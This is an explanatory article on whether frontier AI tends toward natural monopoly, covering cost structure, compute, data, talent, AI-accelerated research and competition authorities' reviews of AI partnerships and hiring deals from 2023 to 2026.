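# Market concentration and natural monopoly in frontier AI

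## The argument that frontier AI tends toward monopoly, 2023 to 2024

Foundation models are large AI models, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given date. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each needs a great deal of compute, the chips and processing time used to train and run models. Since 2023, economists and competition authorities have asked whether the cost of compute leaves room for only a few suppliers, or eventually only one. The answer affects what AI will cost and, if the technology becomes as important as its makers expect, how much power a few firms will hold.

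Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can serve it at lower total cost than two or more could. Water pipes are the usual example. The simplest version uses the cost function

C(q) = F + cq

where q is the number of units a firm sells, c is the cost of supplying each unit, and F is a fixed cost that the firm pays however much it sells. One firm supplying the whole market spends F + cq. Two firms that split the same output spend 2F + cq between them, because each has to pay F. The average cost of a unit, F/q + c, falls as sales grow, which is what economists mean by economies of scale.

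This is a statement about cost, not a prediction of how many firms a real market will have. Two firms may sell products different enough that customers want both. The formula also holds c constant, but a firm that runs short of chips will pay more to supply each additional unit.

### Korinek and Vipra's case

*Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, applies this reasoning to AI. Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia, and Vipra is a researcher at Cornell University. They sort a developer's costs into three kinds. Pre-training, which creates the general model, is a large fixed cost. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to one area of use, is a smaller fixed cost that recurs with each new area. Inference, which means running the model for customers, is a comparatively low variable cost.

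High fixed costs and low running costs give frontier AI economies of scale. It also has economies of scope, because the same model can do different tasks, such as checking computer code and planning a holiday. A firm active in both areas can pre-train one model and fine-tune it for each, while two specialist firms would each have to pre-train their own.

Nobody outside the labs knows well how large the fixed cost is. An earlier version of the paper, Korinek and Vipra's *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2024), was written for a conference that April and gives an estimate of $630 million for Google DeepMind's Gemini, about three quarters of it for compute. By November, Korinek and Vipra were citing $130 million for the compute that trained Gemini Ultra. Both numbers came from the research group Epoch AI.

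The market changed even more than the estimates did. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of other models and OpenAI had most of the market. Their April 2024 version describes two leaders, GPT-4 and Gemini, with other firms competing hard behind them. Korinek and Vipra thought it was unclear whether newcomers such as Elon Musk's xAI could reach the front. Seven months later, and 17 months after its founding, xAI ranked third, and 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4 on LMSYS, a leaderboard on which users compare two models' answers. Users would prefer the first-place model's answer to the fourth-place model's only about 58% of the time.

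OpenAI had cut its price for a given amount of output by 92% in under 20 months, and many observers thought that the leading labs' prices barely covered their running costs. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which firms with near-identical products undercut one another until price falls to running cost. The authors softened their conclusion in response. In April they wrote that the market for the most capable models "will have a tendency towards concentration", but by November they wrote that the cost structure "may create" such a tendency in the future.

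Korinek and Vipra see two ways it could still happen. The first is market tipping, in which a contested market shifts to one or a few lasting winners. Digital platforms tipped because of economies of scale and scope, network effects, data feedback and user inertia. Korinek and Vipra find all of these in AI, though network effects are much weaker, since one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT. But development costs are rising far faster than they did for platforms, so a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer firms. The market is also growing, and they do not claim to know whether it or development costs will grow faster.

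Their remedies for tipping target its causes. Data sharing would weaken the feedback advantage, though it conflicts with privacy law. Common standards for APIs, the interfaces through which developers pay to use a hosted model, would make it easier to change supplier, as would subscription services that bundle several models.

Vertical integration, in which one company owns or controls successive stages of supply, is the other route to monopoly. A company that owns chips, cloud services or a popular office suite could favour its own model and deny rivals an input or access to customers, which competition lawyers call foreclosure. Google designs its own AI chips and puts its models into Gmail. Cloud partnerships can give similar leverage without a merger. Integration may also lower prices, because a single owner does not add a markup at each stage. Korinek and Vipra therefore propose closer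 review of acquisitions and exclusive contracts, stronger powers to stop harmful deals in advance, and perhaps a duty to serve all customers on equal terms, as electricity companies have.

### How many firms can break even

If development costs grow faster than firms' combined earnings for long enough, the market will have room for fewer firms, even if it is growing. As a hypothetical example, suppose that all the firms together earn $60 billion a year after paying their running costs, and that each must spend $10 billion a year on development to stay at the frontier. At most six firms can break even. If combined earnings double to $120 billion while the development cost per firm triples to $30 billion, at most four can break even.

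Six and four are the maximum numbers of firms, and the market can support that many only if they share the pool about equally. In the first case, if one firm takes half of the $60 billion, the other half supports three more, for a total of four.

Price competition further reduces the number of firms the market can support, because it shrinks the pool. Suppose the $60 billion was $100 billion of revenue less $40 billion of running costs. If rivals cut prices by 30% and customers buy no more than before, revenue falls to $70 billion and the pool to $30 billion, so only three firms can break even. But cheaper AI attracts more use. If volume rises by half, revenue is $105 billion and running costs are $60 billion, which leaves $45 billion, enough for four firms. If prices fall to running cost, the pool is zero at any volume.

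Firms can keep selling at prices too low to recover their development costs. That money is already spent, so any price above running cost is better than no sale, and investors may cover losses for years in the hope of backing a survivor. Eventually some firms cannot raise the money for their next model and drop out, and the remaining firms can charge more. Korinek and Vipra describe this kind of shake-out for digital platforms. They suspect that rising costs already played a part in 2024, when Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai gave up key staff to larger companies in hiring deals. Because a price war like that of November 2024 could either precede a shake-out or be part of lasting competition, the monopoly argument is hard to test while the war continues.

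### Compute, and the case for algorithms

Whether development costs outgrow the market depends mostly on compute. Korinek and Vipra start from scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves when its developer trains it with more compute. Following these laws, labs had increased the compute in frontier models about fourfold a year for 15 years, and their spending on it about threefold a year. At about that rate, spending would rise from $130 million in 2023 to almost $4 billion by 2026 and around $350 billion by 2030.

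Few companies supply compute. Wells Fargo estimated in February 2024 that Nvidia held 98% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the type of chip that most labs train on. That figure leaves out other types of chip, including the ones Google makes for itself, so it overstates Nvidia's share of all AI compute. Synergy Research Group, a market-data firm, estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google received a little over 60% of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025. That spending covers all cloud computing, not just AI. A new lab without its own data centres will probably rent from a company that also sells AI models or has invested in a lab that does.

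The strongest challenge to the scaling argument comes from Jared Kaplan, who helped discover the scaling laws and is now chief science officer of Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. On rough assumptions (an Nvidia H100 chip at 40% of its peak speed, rented for $2 an hour), 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. The old trend would have predicted nearly thirty times as much.

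"Most" leaves room for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN's *Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement is consistent with larger training runs for Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable. Kaplan also has a commercial interest in how outsiders judge Anthropic's efficiency, and the training records are private.

If the disclosure is accurate, it weakens the version of the monopoly argument in which the cost of a single training run drives out other firms. It weakens the general version much less. F covers everything a firm must spend before it has a model to sell, including researchers' pay, failed experiments and the search for better algorithms, and Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

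Better algorithms do help labs that follow the leaders. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that reaching a given capability takes about six times less training compute each year, so a $140 million run would cost about $23 million a year later and $4 million the year after that. MIRI, a research institute that campaigns for limits on AI development, estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) that the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year for labs matching a capability that another lab has already reached. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of that post objected that a few wasteful models, such as Grok 3, produce most of the effect, because almost any successor would look efficient beside them. On either estimate, the compute needed to match an existing model falls quickly, and developers of low-priced models and of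 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have taken advantage of this.

At the frontier, the effect may be the opposite. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that many algorithmic improvements help more as training compute grows. In an example with made-up numbers, a technique that saves 10% on a small run gives a fourfold gain on a run 100,000 times larger. If many improvements work like this, the lab with the most compute also benefits most from them, and algorithms add to the advantage of scale.

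### Data

Developers have used much of the good public text, and its owners have begun to restrict access. By 2024, 79% of US news sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. Companies that own platforms can train on what their users post, as Google does with YouTube and xAI with X.

Other developers have to buy training data. In 2024 News Corp licensed its newspapers' content to OpenAI in a deal that The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, valued at more than $250 million over five years. Reuters reported that Google was paying Reddit about $60 million a year for its content. The cost of such a licence doesn't depend on how many people use the model, so it is part of the fixed cost, F. A licence shuts out rivals only if it is exclusive, and Reddit later licensed its posts to OpenAI as well. Developers can avoid licensing by training on synthetic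 data, which is text generated by models, but generating it takes compute.

User feedback is the part of the data argument that most resembles arguments about platform monopolies. The developer of a popular model collects more conversations and uses them to improve the model, which makes it more popular still. But according to Korinek and Vipra, the economist Joshua Gans showed that such a loop can favour the firm that is behind if the returns to additional data fall fast enough.

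The condition is easier to see with invented numbers. A leader has 100 units of data and gains 50 in a year, while a laggard has 10 and gains 10. If quality rises with the square root of data, the leader improves by 2.2 points and the laggard by 1.3, so the gap widens. If quality rises with the logarithm of data (one point for every doubling), the leader improves by about 0.6 points and the laggard by 1, so the gap narrows even though the leader collected five times as much new data. But the gap will not close while the leader keeps collecting five times as much as the laggard.

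*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reaches the opposite result from different assumptions. In their model, greater capability brings increasing economic returns, and the market tips to a single winner once firms accumulate useful data faster than old data loses its value. Neither model settles the empirical question of which case describes real chatbots. Korinek and Vipra think user data is not the main source of improvement, which would make the loop weak in either direction.

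### Talent

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and learning takes years. They want to work where the compute is, alongside others with the same skills, so a new company usually has to hire from the leading ones and pay extra. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman was talking about a competitor, and Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few senior recruits could expect such sums. That summer The New York Times reported that Meta had hired a 24-year-old researcher for roughly $250 million over four years, or about $60 million a year. That is close to half the rough price of a 10^26-operation training run.

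Pay on this scale raises the cost of entry, which a company with profits from another business can bear more easily than a start-up can. But bidding for researchers also spreads knowledge between firms. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and researchers who change employers take with them a good sense of which ideas worked, so the need for talent is a weaker barrier to entry than the need for chips.

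### The intelligence feedback loop

One mechanism in Korinek and Vipra's paper, which they call the intelligence feedback loop, has no counterpart among platforms. AI models help write the software and run the experiments that go into the next model, so a lab with a better internal model than its competitors will make the next advance sooner and then have a still better model to work with. If further progress does not become difficult too quickly, the lab's lead grows at every step until nobody can compete.

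In 2024 they had only slight evidence, such as Google's statement that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, according to company figures that Kwa (2026) analysed. More code does not necessarily mean more research, but Kwa, who works at the nonprofit evaluator METR, concluded on standard economic assumptions that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, a conclusion that colleagues at METR disputed.

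For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks at the company, saw internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The central estimate was 1.9 times, based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8, and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

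Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so readers cannot check the conclusion. The redactions do show that Anthropic considers its methods worth keeping from competitors, as one would expect if know-how were an entry barrier.

Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress takes a great deal of help from AI. (Cotra is at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Capability depends on training compute and algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the output with the same experimental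 compute takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times the labour. Because the easy ideas are found first, the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. This is Korinek and Vipra's condition about difficulty, and it determines whether the feedback loop keeps accelerating or levels off.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts that AI caused most of that acceleration. A lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and accounting for that extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. This matters for market structure because a rival with enough money can buy experimental compute too. In that case, the acceleration looks more like a rising fixed cost than a feedback loop available only to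 the leader.

Even if METR's central estimate is right, it compares Anthropic with Anthropic's own past. A lead widens only when the leader improves faster than its rivals, and a lab that starts behind can double its pace and only catch up. METR's figure fell to 1.4 times when it included other developers' models. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

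On LessWrong, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist thinks catching up is a likely explanation for Anthropic's speedup. On the public version of the index, each lab's progress roughly doubled in speed once, OpenAI's in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Anthropic's jump may be the result of the same improvement in training, a year later. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had said of an earlier jump that Anthropic "may have simply caught up". *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a passage in which Anthropic credited the gains in its Mythos Preview model to human research.

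Still, nostalgebraist also finds that Anthropic is now moving faster than OpenAI. If that lasts, the gap will widen, and the loop would be one possible reason. Comparing internal models would settle it, since those are what the labs' researchers work with. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of Kaplan's disclosure, counts three unreleased Anthropic models on the company's charts, the newest well ahead of anything it sells. OpenAI's charts also include an unreleased model, from November. Both companies have published how well their models predict text after pre-training, and both curves improve over time. But that measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

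## Competition authorities examine AI partnerships and hiring deals, 2023 to 2026

Competition authorities had to act before anyone knew whether development costs would outgrow the market. They focused on vertical integration, the second route to monopoly that Korinek and Vipra identify, because by 2023 the largest cloud companies were investing billions of dollars in labs that rented chips from them.

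### The CMA's warnings

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) launched a review of foundation models in May 2023. *AI Foundation Models* (2023), which the CMA published four months later, left open whether the market would stay competitive. Many developers could keep competing if they all had access to data, compute and skilled staff, and if open-weight models stayed good enough to build on. But if the best models came to need private data or far more compute, a few firms could gain lasting market power. The CMA proposed seven voluntary principles: access to inputs, diversity of models, choice for customers, flexibility to switch, fair dealing, transparency and accountability.

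By April 2024 the CMA was more worried. Developers had released over 120 foundation models in about six months, but a handful of large companies supplied the compute and owned the products through which most people would use AI. The CMA's update, also titled *AI Foundation Models* (2024), named three risks. Firms that control compute, data or expertise could withhold them from rival developers. Incumbents could use their hold on phones, search engines and office software to steer customers toward their own models. Partnerships could extend these firms' existing power. The CMA counted more than 90 partnerships involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, and suspected that companies had structured some of them to avoid merger review. It also accepted that an independent developer might need such a partner to succeed.

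A cloud company normally gains by renting chips to anyone who pays, but it may lose money overall if the customer threatens another of its businesses. If a start-up would bring in $100 million of profit as a cloud customer but take $300 million from the cloud company's search engine, the company would earn more by refusing to serve it, provided the start-up could not rent enough chips elsewhere. The risk of foreclosure therefore depends on how many other cloud companies have spare capacity and no similar reason to refuse.

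On 23 July 2024 the CMA, the European Commission, the US Department of Justice and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a joint statement on competition in AI. They described much the same three risks and agreed on the principles of fair dealing, interoperability and choice. The statement created no new powers, and each authority continued to decide cases under its own law.

### Partnerships under merger law

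Under the UK's Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA must establish jurisdiction over a deal before it can act on any harm to competition. One company must have gained at least material influence over another's commercial policy. The higher levels of control are de facto control, which is the ability to decide that policy, and full legal control. At the time of most of the AI cases, the target also needed UK turnover above £70 million, or the two companies together needed at least 25% of the UK supply of some product. The CMA generally has four months to start an in-depth investigation of a completed deal.

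A company can gain material influence over another without owning many of its shares. In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), the CMA reasoned that a compute or distribution contract could be enough if it made the developer dependent on its supplier, for instance through exclusivity. Mistral, a French developer, did not depend on Microsoft in this way. Microsoft supplied a modest part of its compute, Amazon also distributed its models, and Microsoft's €15 million investment would convert into less than 1% of its shares.

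The CMA closed its cases on Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic for different reasons. In *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, it did not decide whether Amazon had material influence, because Anthropic's UK sales were too small and the companies' combined share was below 25%. In *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), it found that Google did not have material influence, because Google's shares carried no votes, it had no right to a board seat, and other investors had similar rights to consult Anthropic's management.

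The CMA concluded in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since its first investment in 2019, and Microsoft agreed. OpenAI sold nothing in the UK in 2019, so the CMA saw no reason to investigate then. By the time OpenAI mattered commercially, the deadline for reviewing that influence had passed, and the CMA could step in only if Microsoft had since gone from influencing OpenAI to controlling it.

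In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow, and OpenAI reinstated him within days. Afterwards, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) suspected that Microsoft had de facto control of OpenAI. It requested comments on 8 December 2023 and reached its decision on 5 March 2025 (*Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, 2023). In those 15 months, OpenAI's need for compute grew, and Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new capacity, except for OpenAI's API. OpenAI also began the Stargate data-centre project with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. The CMA found no de facto control, mainly because these changes had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft. It added that this finding did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

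The European Commission began examining the same partnership in January 2024, according to Silicon UK's *UK Regulator Declines To Investigate Microsoft's Mistral AI Deal*. Fortune (2024) reported that by May, officials saw no need for a formal investigation because the deal fell short of a takeover. Germany's cartel office, the Bundeskartellamt, had already decided in November 2023 that Microsoft did not have to notify it of the partnership, but it would look again if Microsoft's influence grew.

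The CMA assessed harm to competition in only one of its five cases. In that case, *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), it treated the hiring as a merger and cleared it. The Bundeskartellamt also considered the hiring a takeover but could not review it because Inflection did too little business in Germany.

| Authority | Deal | Date | Legal test | Outcome |
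|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA | Microsoft–Mistral | 17 May 2024 | Material influence | No jurisdiction |
| CMA | Microsoft–Inflection | 4 September 2024 | Jurisdiction, then harm to competition | Jurisdiction; no harm found |
| CMA | Amazon–Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | UK turnover and share of supply | No jurisdiction |
| CMA | Google–Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | Material influence | No jurisdiction |
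| CMA | Microsoft–OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Move from material influence to de facto control | No jurisdiction |
| European Commission | Microsoft–OpenAI | January to June 2024 | Lasting control | No formal merger investigation |
| European Commission | Microsoft–Mistral | From February 2024 | Preliminary examination | No formal merger investigation |
| Bundeskartellamt | Microsoft–OpenAI | 15 November 2023 | Duty to notify | No jurisdiction |
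| Bundeskartellamt | Microsoft–Inflection | 29 November 2024 | Takeover and national thresholds | A takeover, but no jurisdiction |

Eight of these nine outcomes are therefore weak evidence that the deals were harmless. Parliament has since allowed the CMA to review more deals. From January 2025, the CMA can review a deal if one company has at least a third of a UK market and UK turnover above £350 million, even if the two companies' products don't overlap. For the largest buyers, this removes the obstacle the CMA faced in the Amazon–Anthropic case, but the CMA still has to show that the buyer has at least material influence over the other company.

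### Reverse acqui-hires

A reverse acqui-hire is a deal in which a larger company hires a start-up's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the company. In one such deal, in March 2024, Microsoft hired almost all of the team at Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi. The hires included two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, who went on to lead a new division called Microsoft AI. Microsoft also bought a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology and paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any legal claims over the hiring. It enlarged an existing line of credit to Inflection, lifted restrictions on how Inflection could use the money, and agreed to lend back some engineers during the transition.

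The CMA blacked out the prices in its published decision. Bloomberg reported a total of about $650 million, with roughly $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the waiver. The licence fee takes the place of a purchase price because the start-up can use it to repay investors, who would otherwise lose most of their investment when the staff left. Inflection continued under new management, selling to businesses. Because Microsoft bought no shares and took only a non-exclusive licence, it probably did not have to notify US authorities in advance.

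Microsoft told the CMA that it had no use for the rest of Inflection because it already had its own chatbot, Copilot, and did not want Pi's users or trademark. The CMA did not think this settled whether a merger had taken place. It reasoned that AI products go out of date quickly without further development, so the team was the core of the business, and the licence allowed that team to continue its old plans inside Microsoft. The CMA also said that acquiring a team with relevant know-how could count as a merger even without other assets.

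To review Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority still had to show a combined share of supply of at least 25%. It measured share by UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024 and counted ChatGPT's visits as Microsoft's, reasoning that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. Inflection added at most five percentage points to the combined share.

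That small share also explains why the CMA found no harm. Pi was about as capable as many of its competitors, but Inflection had failed to keep or increase its users. Rivals did not see Pi's emphasis on emotional intelligence as a serious threat and could copy its features if customers came to want them. None of the business customers who had considered Inflection's model could name a feature that made it better than the alternatives. This fits Korinek and Vipra's suspicion that rising costs were already driving weaker developers out in 2024. Because Inflection was struggling, the decision is a limited precedent for similar deals involving successful labs.

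Amazon and Google made similar deals that summer. In June 2024 Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and much of his team, and licensed Adept's technology. The New York Times put the price at about $330 million. In August Google paid $2.7 billion, according to The Wall Street Journal, to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founder Noam Shazeer, who became one of the three leaders of Google's Gemini work. Google took only about a fifth of Character.AI's staff, so a test based on hiring nearly everyone would not have covered the deal, even though it was by far the largest of the three by value.

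US authorities looked into all three deals. The FTC was investigating the Inflection deal by June 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal report that LexBlog cites. Reuters reported in July that the FTC had asked Amazon about Adept, and Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the Justice Department was examining Google's deal with Character.AI. No authority blocked any of them. In July 2025 Google made a similar deal, paying a reported $2.4 billion to license the technology of Windsurf, a coding start-up, and hire its leaders. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Bloomberg that the agency would look at whether companies were using such deals to escape merger review.

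### The terms of the cloud partnerships

The FTC could study partnerships without first deciding whether they were mergers, because it has a separate power to demand company documents for research. In January 2024 it sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. It published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then, according to public reports, Microsoft had committed $13.75 billion to OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion to Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion to Anthropic.

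The cloud companies received equity or profit rights, along with a share of revenue. Some also had the right to advise their partner's management or to hear about important decisions early. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for most of the period the FTC studied. At least one developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good and as current as those on its own API, so it could not attract customers to the API by releasing a better model there first.

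The developers also had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. Anthropic reportedly agreed to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years. FTC staff called this circular spending, and it lowers the net cost of the investment. For example, if a cloud company invests $4 billion, gets all of it back in cloud fees, and spends $2.4 billion supplying the service, its $4 billion stake has cost it $2.4 billion. If the developer fails, the cloud company can rent the chips to somebody else or use them itself, as one of the companies noted in an internal document.

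These deals covered costs that the developers could not yet have paid from sales. They therefore probably increased the number of labs at the frontier, while making the new labs dependent on companies that were building competing models.

FTC staff saw three possible kinds of harm. First, cloud companies might favour their partners when chips were scarce. One company had written in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. This shows a shortage, but not a decision to exclude anyone. Second, developers might find it hard to leave their partners' clouds. Changes in OpenAI's public code suggest that it was still moving its software to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after the companies announced their partnership. Amazon and Google also offer their own AI chips only through their own clouds. Third, the cloud companies could learn things that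 would help them compete with their partners. One company had access to the output of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on that output.

Lina Khan, then FTC chair, said in the agency's press release that such partnerships can "create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of key inputs. Commissioner Ferguson voted to publish the contract terms, but in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) he advised readers to skip the staff's discussion of possible harms or to read it "with tremendous skepticism". Ferguson, who became chairman three days later, objected that a quick study of three partnerships could not support predictions about the industry. The staff had themselves written that measuring the effect on competition was beyond the scope of their study. Ferguson still shared the concern about competition, and wrote that the FTC must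 make sure that large technology companies do not control AI developers in order to weaken them as competitors.

The contracts have since become less exclusive. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute. The next month OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of compute from Microsoft. These changes reduce each lab's dependence on a single supplier, but most of the money still goes to the same few cloud companies.

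### Google search and the CMA's new powers

The most detailed court ruling on AI and market power came from a case about search engines. In August 2024, US federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising, largely by paying companies such as Apple and Samsung to make Google their default search engine. These payments totaled $26.3 billion in 2021. The remedies trial took place in April and May 2025, when hundreds of millions of people were already using ChatGPT.

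Mehta treated generative AI as a new competitor to Google. Nobody at the first trial had described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but at the second an Apple executive testified that searches in the Safari browser had fallen for the first time, which he attributed to AI. In his decision of 2 September 2025, Mehta concluded that AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than any traditional search company had been for decades, with the possible exception of Microsoft. Partly for this reason, he rejected the Justice Department's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he let Google go on paying for placement as long as the contracts were not exclusive.

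But Mehta also saw that Google could use the same methods to win the chatbot market. Google had begun paying Samsung to install its Gemini app on phones in January 2025. The ban on exclusive contracts therefore covers Gemini as well as search, and Google cannot make phone manufacturers distribute Gemini as a condition of licensing its app store. In December 2025, he limited default contracts for search and AI apps to one year so that rivals can bid regularly.

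He also ordered Google to share part of its search index and some data on how people use its results with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. An AI company can use an index to find current information for its chatbot's answers, and OpenAI had tried unsuccessfully to get access to Google's search results. The order addresses the data feedback loop more directly than any of the merger cases did, but it concerns search data and does not reduce the cost of training a model.

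Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the data-sharing order in the meantime. The Justice Department and most of the states that had joined the case filed their own appeal in February. Both appeals went to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC.

In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA set conduct rules for a company without identifying a merger or proving that the company broke the law. The CMA must first designate the company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity, as it did for Google in general search in October 2025. The designation covers AI Mode and the AI-written answers in Google's search results, but not the Gemini assistant, though the CMA said it would keep that exclusion under review. In January 2026 it proposed rules on fair ranking and choice screens, and a right for publishers to keep their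 content out of Google's AI answers without disappearing from ordinary search.

Cloud services affect the cost of building models more directly. In January 2025 the CMA provisionally found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google all held strong positions in supplying the specialised compute for AI, as it noted in its OpenAI decision. The final report of its cloud inquiry, published in July 2025, estimated that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30% to 40% of UK spending on basic cloud infrastructure, which includes much more than AI. The inquiry group criticised the fees and technical barriers that discourage customers from switching, and recommended that the CMA consider designating both companies under its new powers.

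## Cheap models, open weights and measured market shares, 2023 to 2026

If anyone could build a good model cheaply, it would matter less who owns the chips and the cloud. A Google researcher argued this in an internal memo that someone leaked on Discord. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (a moat here is a lasting advantage over competitors). They confirmed that it was genuine and said they disagreed with it.

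### The "no moat" memo

The researcher had been watching hobbyists work with LLaMA, a Meta model that leaked online in March 2023. Within weeks of the leak, hobbyists were adapting the model to new uses, often on a single computer, with a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

LoRA leaves the original model alone and trains a small correction to it. A model stores its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, in large matrices. LoRA replaces a matrix W, which has d rows and k columns, with

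W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all d × k numbers in W, but LoRA adjusts only the r × (d + k) numbers in B and A. If d and k are both 5,120 and r is 8, LoRA trains 81,920 numbers instead of 26 million, or about 0.3% as many.

According to the memo, open developers were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. The $100 covered only fine-tuning, since Meta had already paid the large fixed cost of pre-training LLaMA. The cheap models were also weaker than they looked. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023), published later that month, tested models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters rated their answers about as highly as ChatGPT's, but the models had barely improved on tasks that the training examples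 didn't cover.

The forecast was partly right, as US companies now build products on free models. The coding company Cursor based its Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and Airbnb and DoorDash also use Chinese models, according to 凤凰网's *美国AI风投报告，前三名全是中国模型* (2026). But adapting a model still takes specialists. In a 2026 survey for the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, only 10% of AI developers trained their models further, up from 6% a year earlier, and 91% of those who did relied on outside help, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026).

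The memo also predicted that people would not pay for a restricted model once a free one was about as good, and it called giant models a handicap. Businesses kept paying for restricted models, perhaps because the free ones were never quite good enough for their hardest work. Open developers later built giant models themselves. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026), for example, describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 as unusually large for an open-weight model.

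### What DeepSeek's costs showed

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab funded by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released an open-weight model called V3 on 26 December 2024. On many benchmarks it was about as good as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that May. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The cost was low partly because V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), so training takes much less computation than the model's size suggests.

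On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 trained to reason through problems step by step. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding, but DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. A week later Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion in one day, as investors wondered whether AI needed so many chips.

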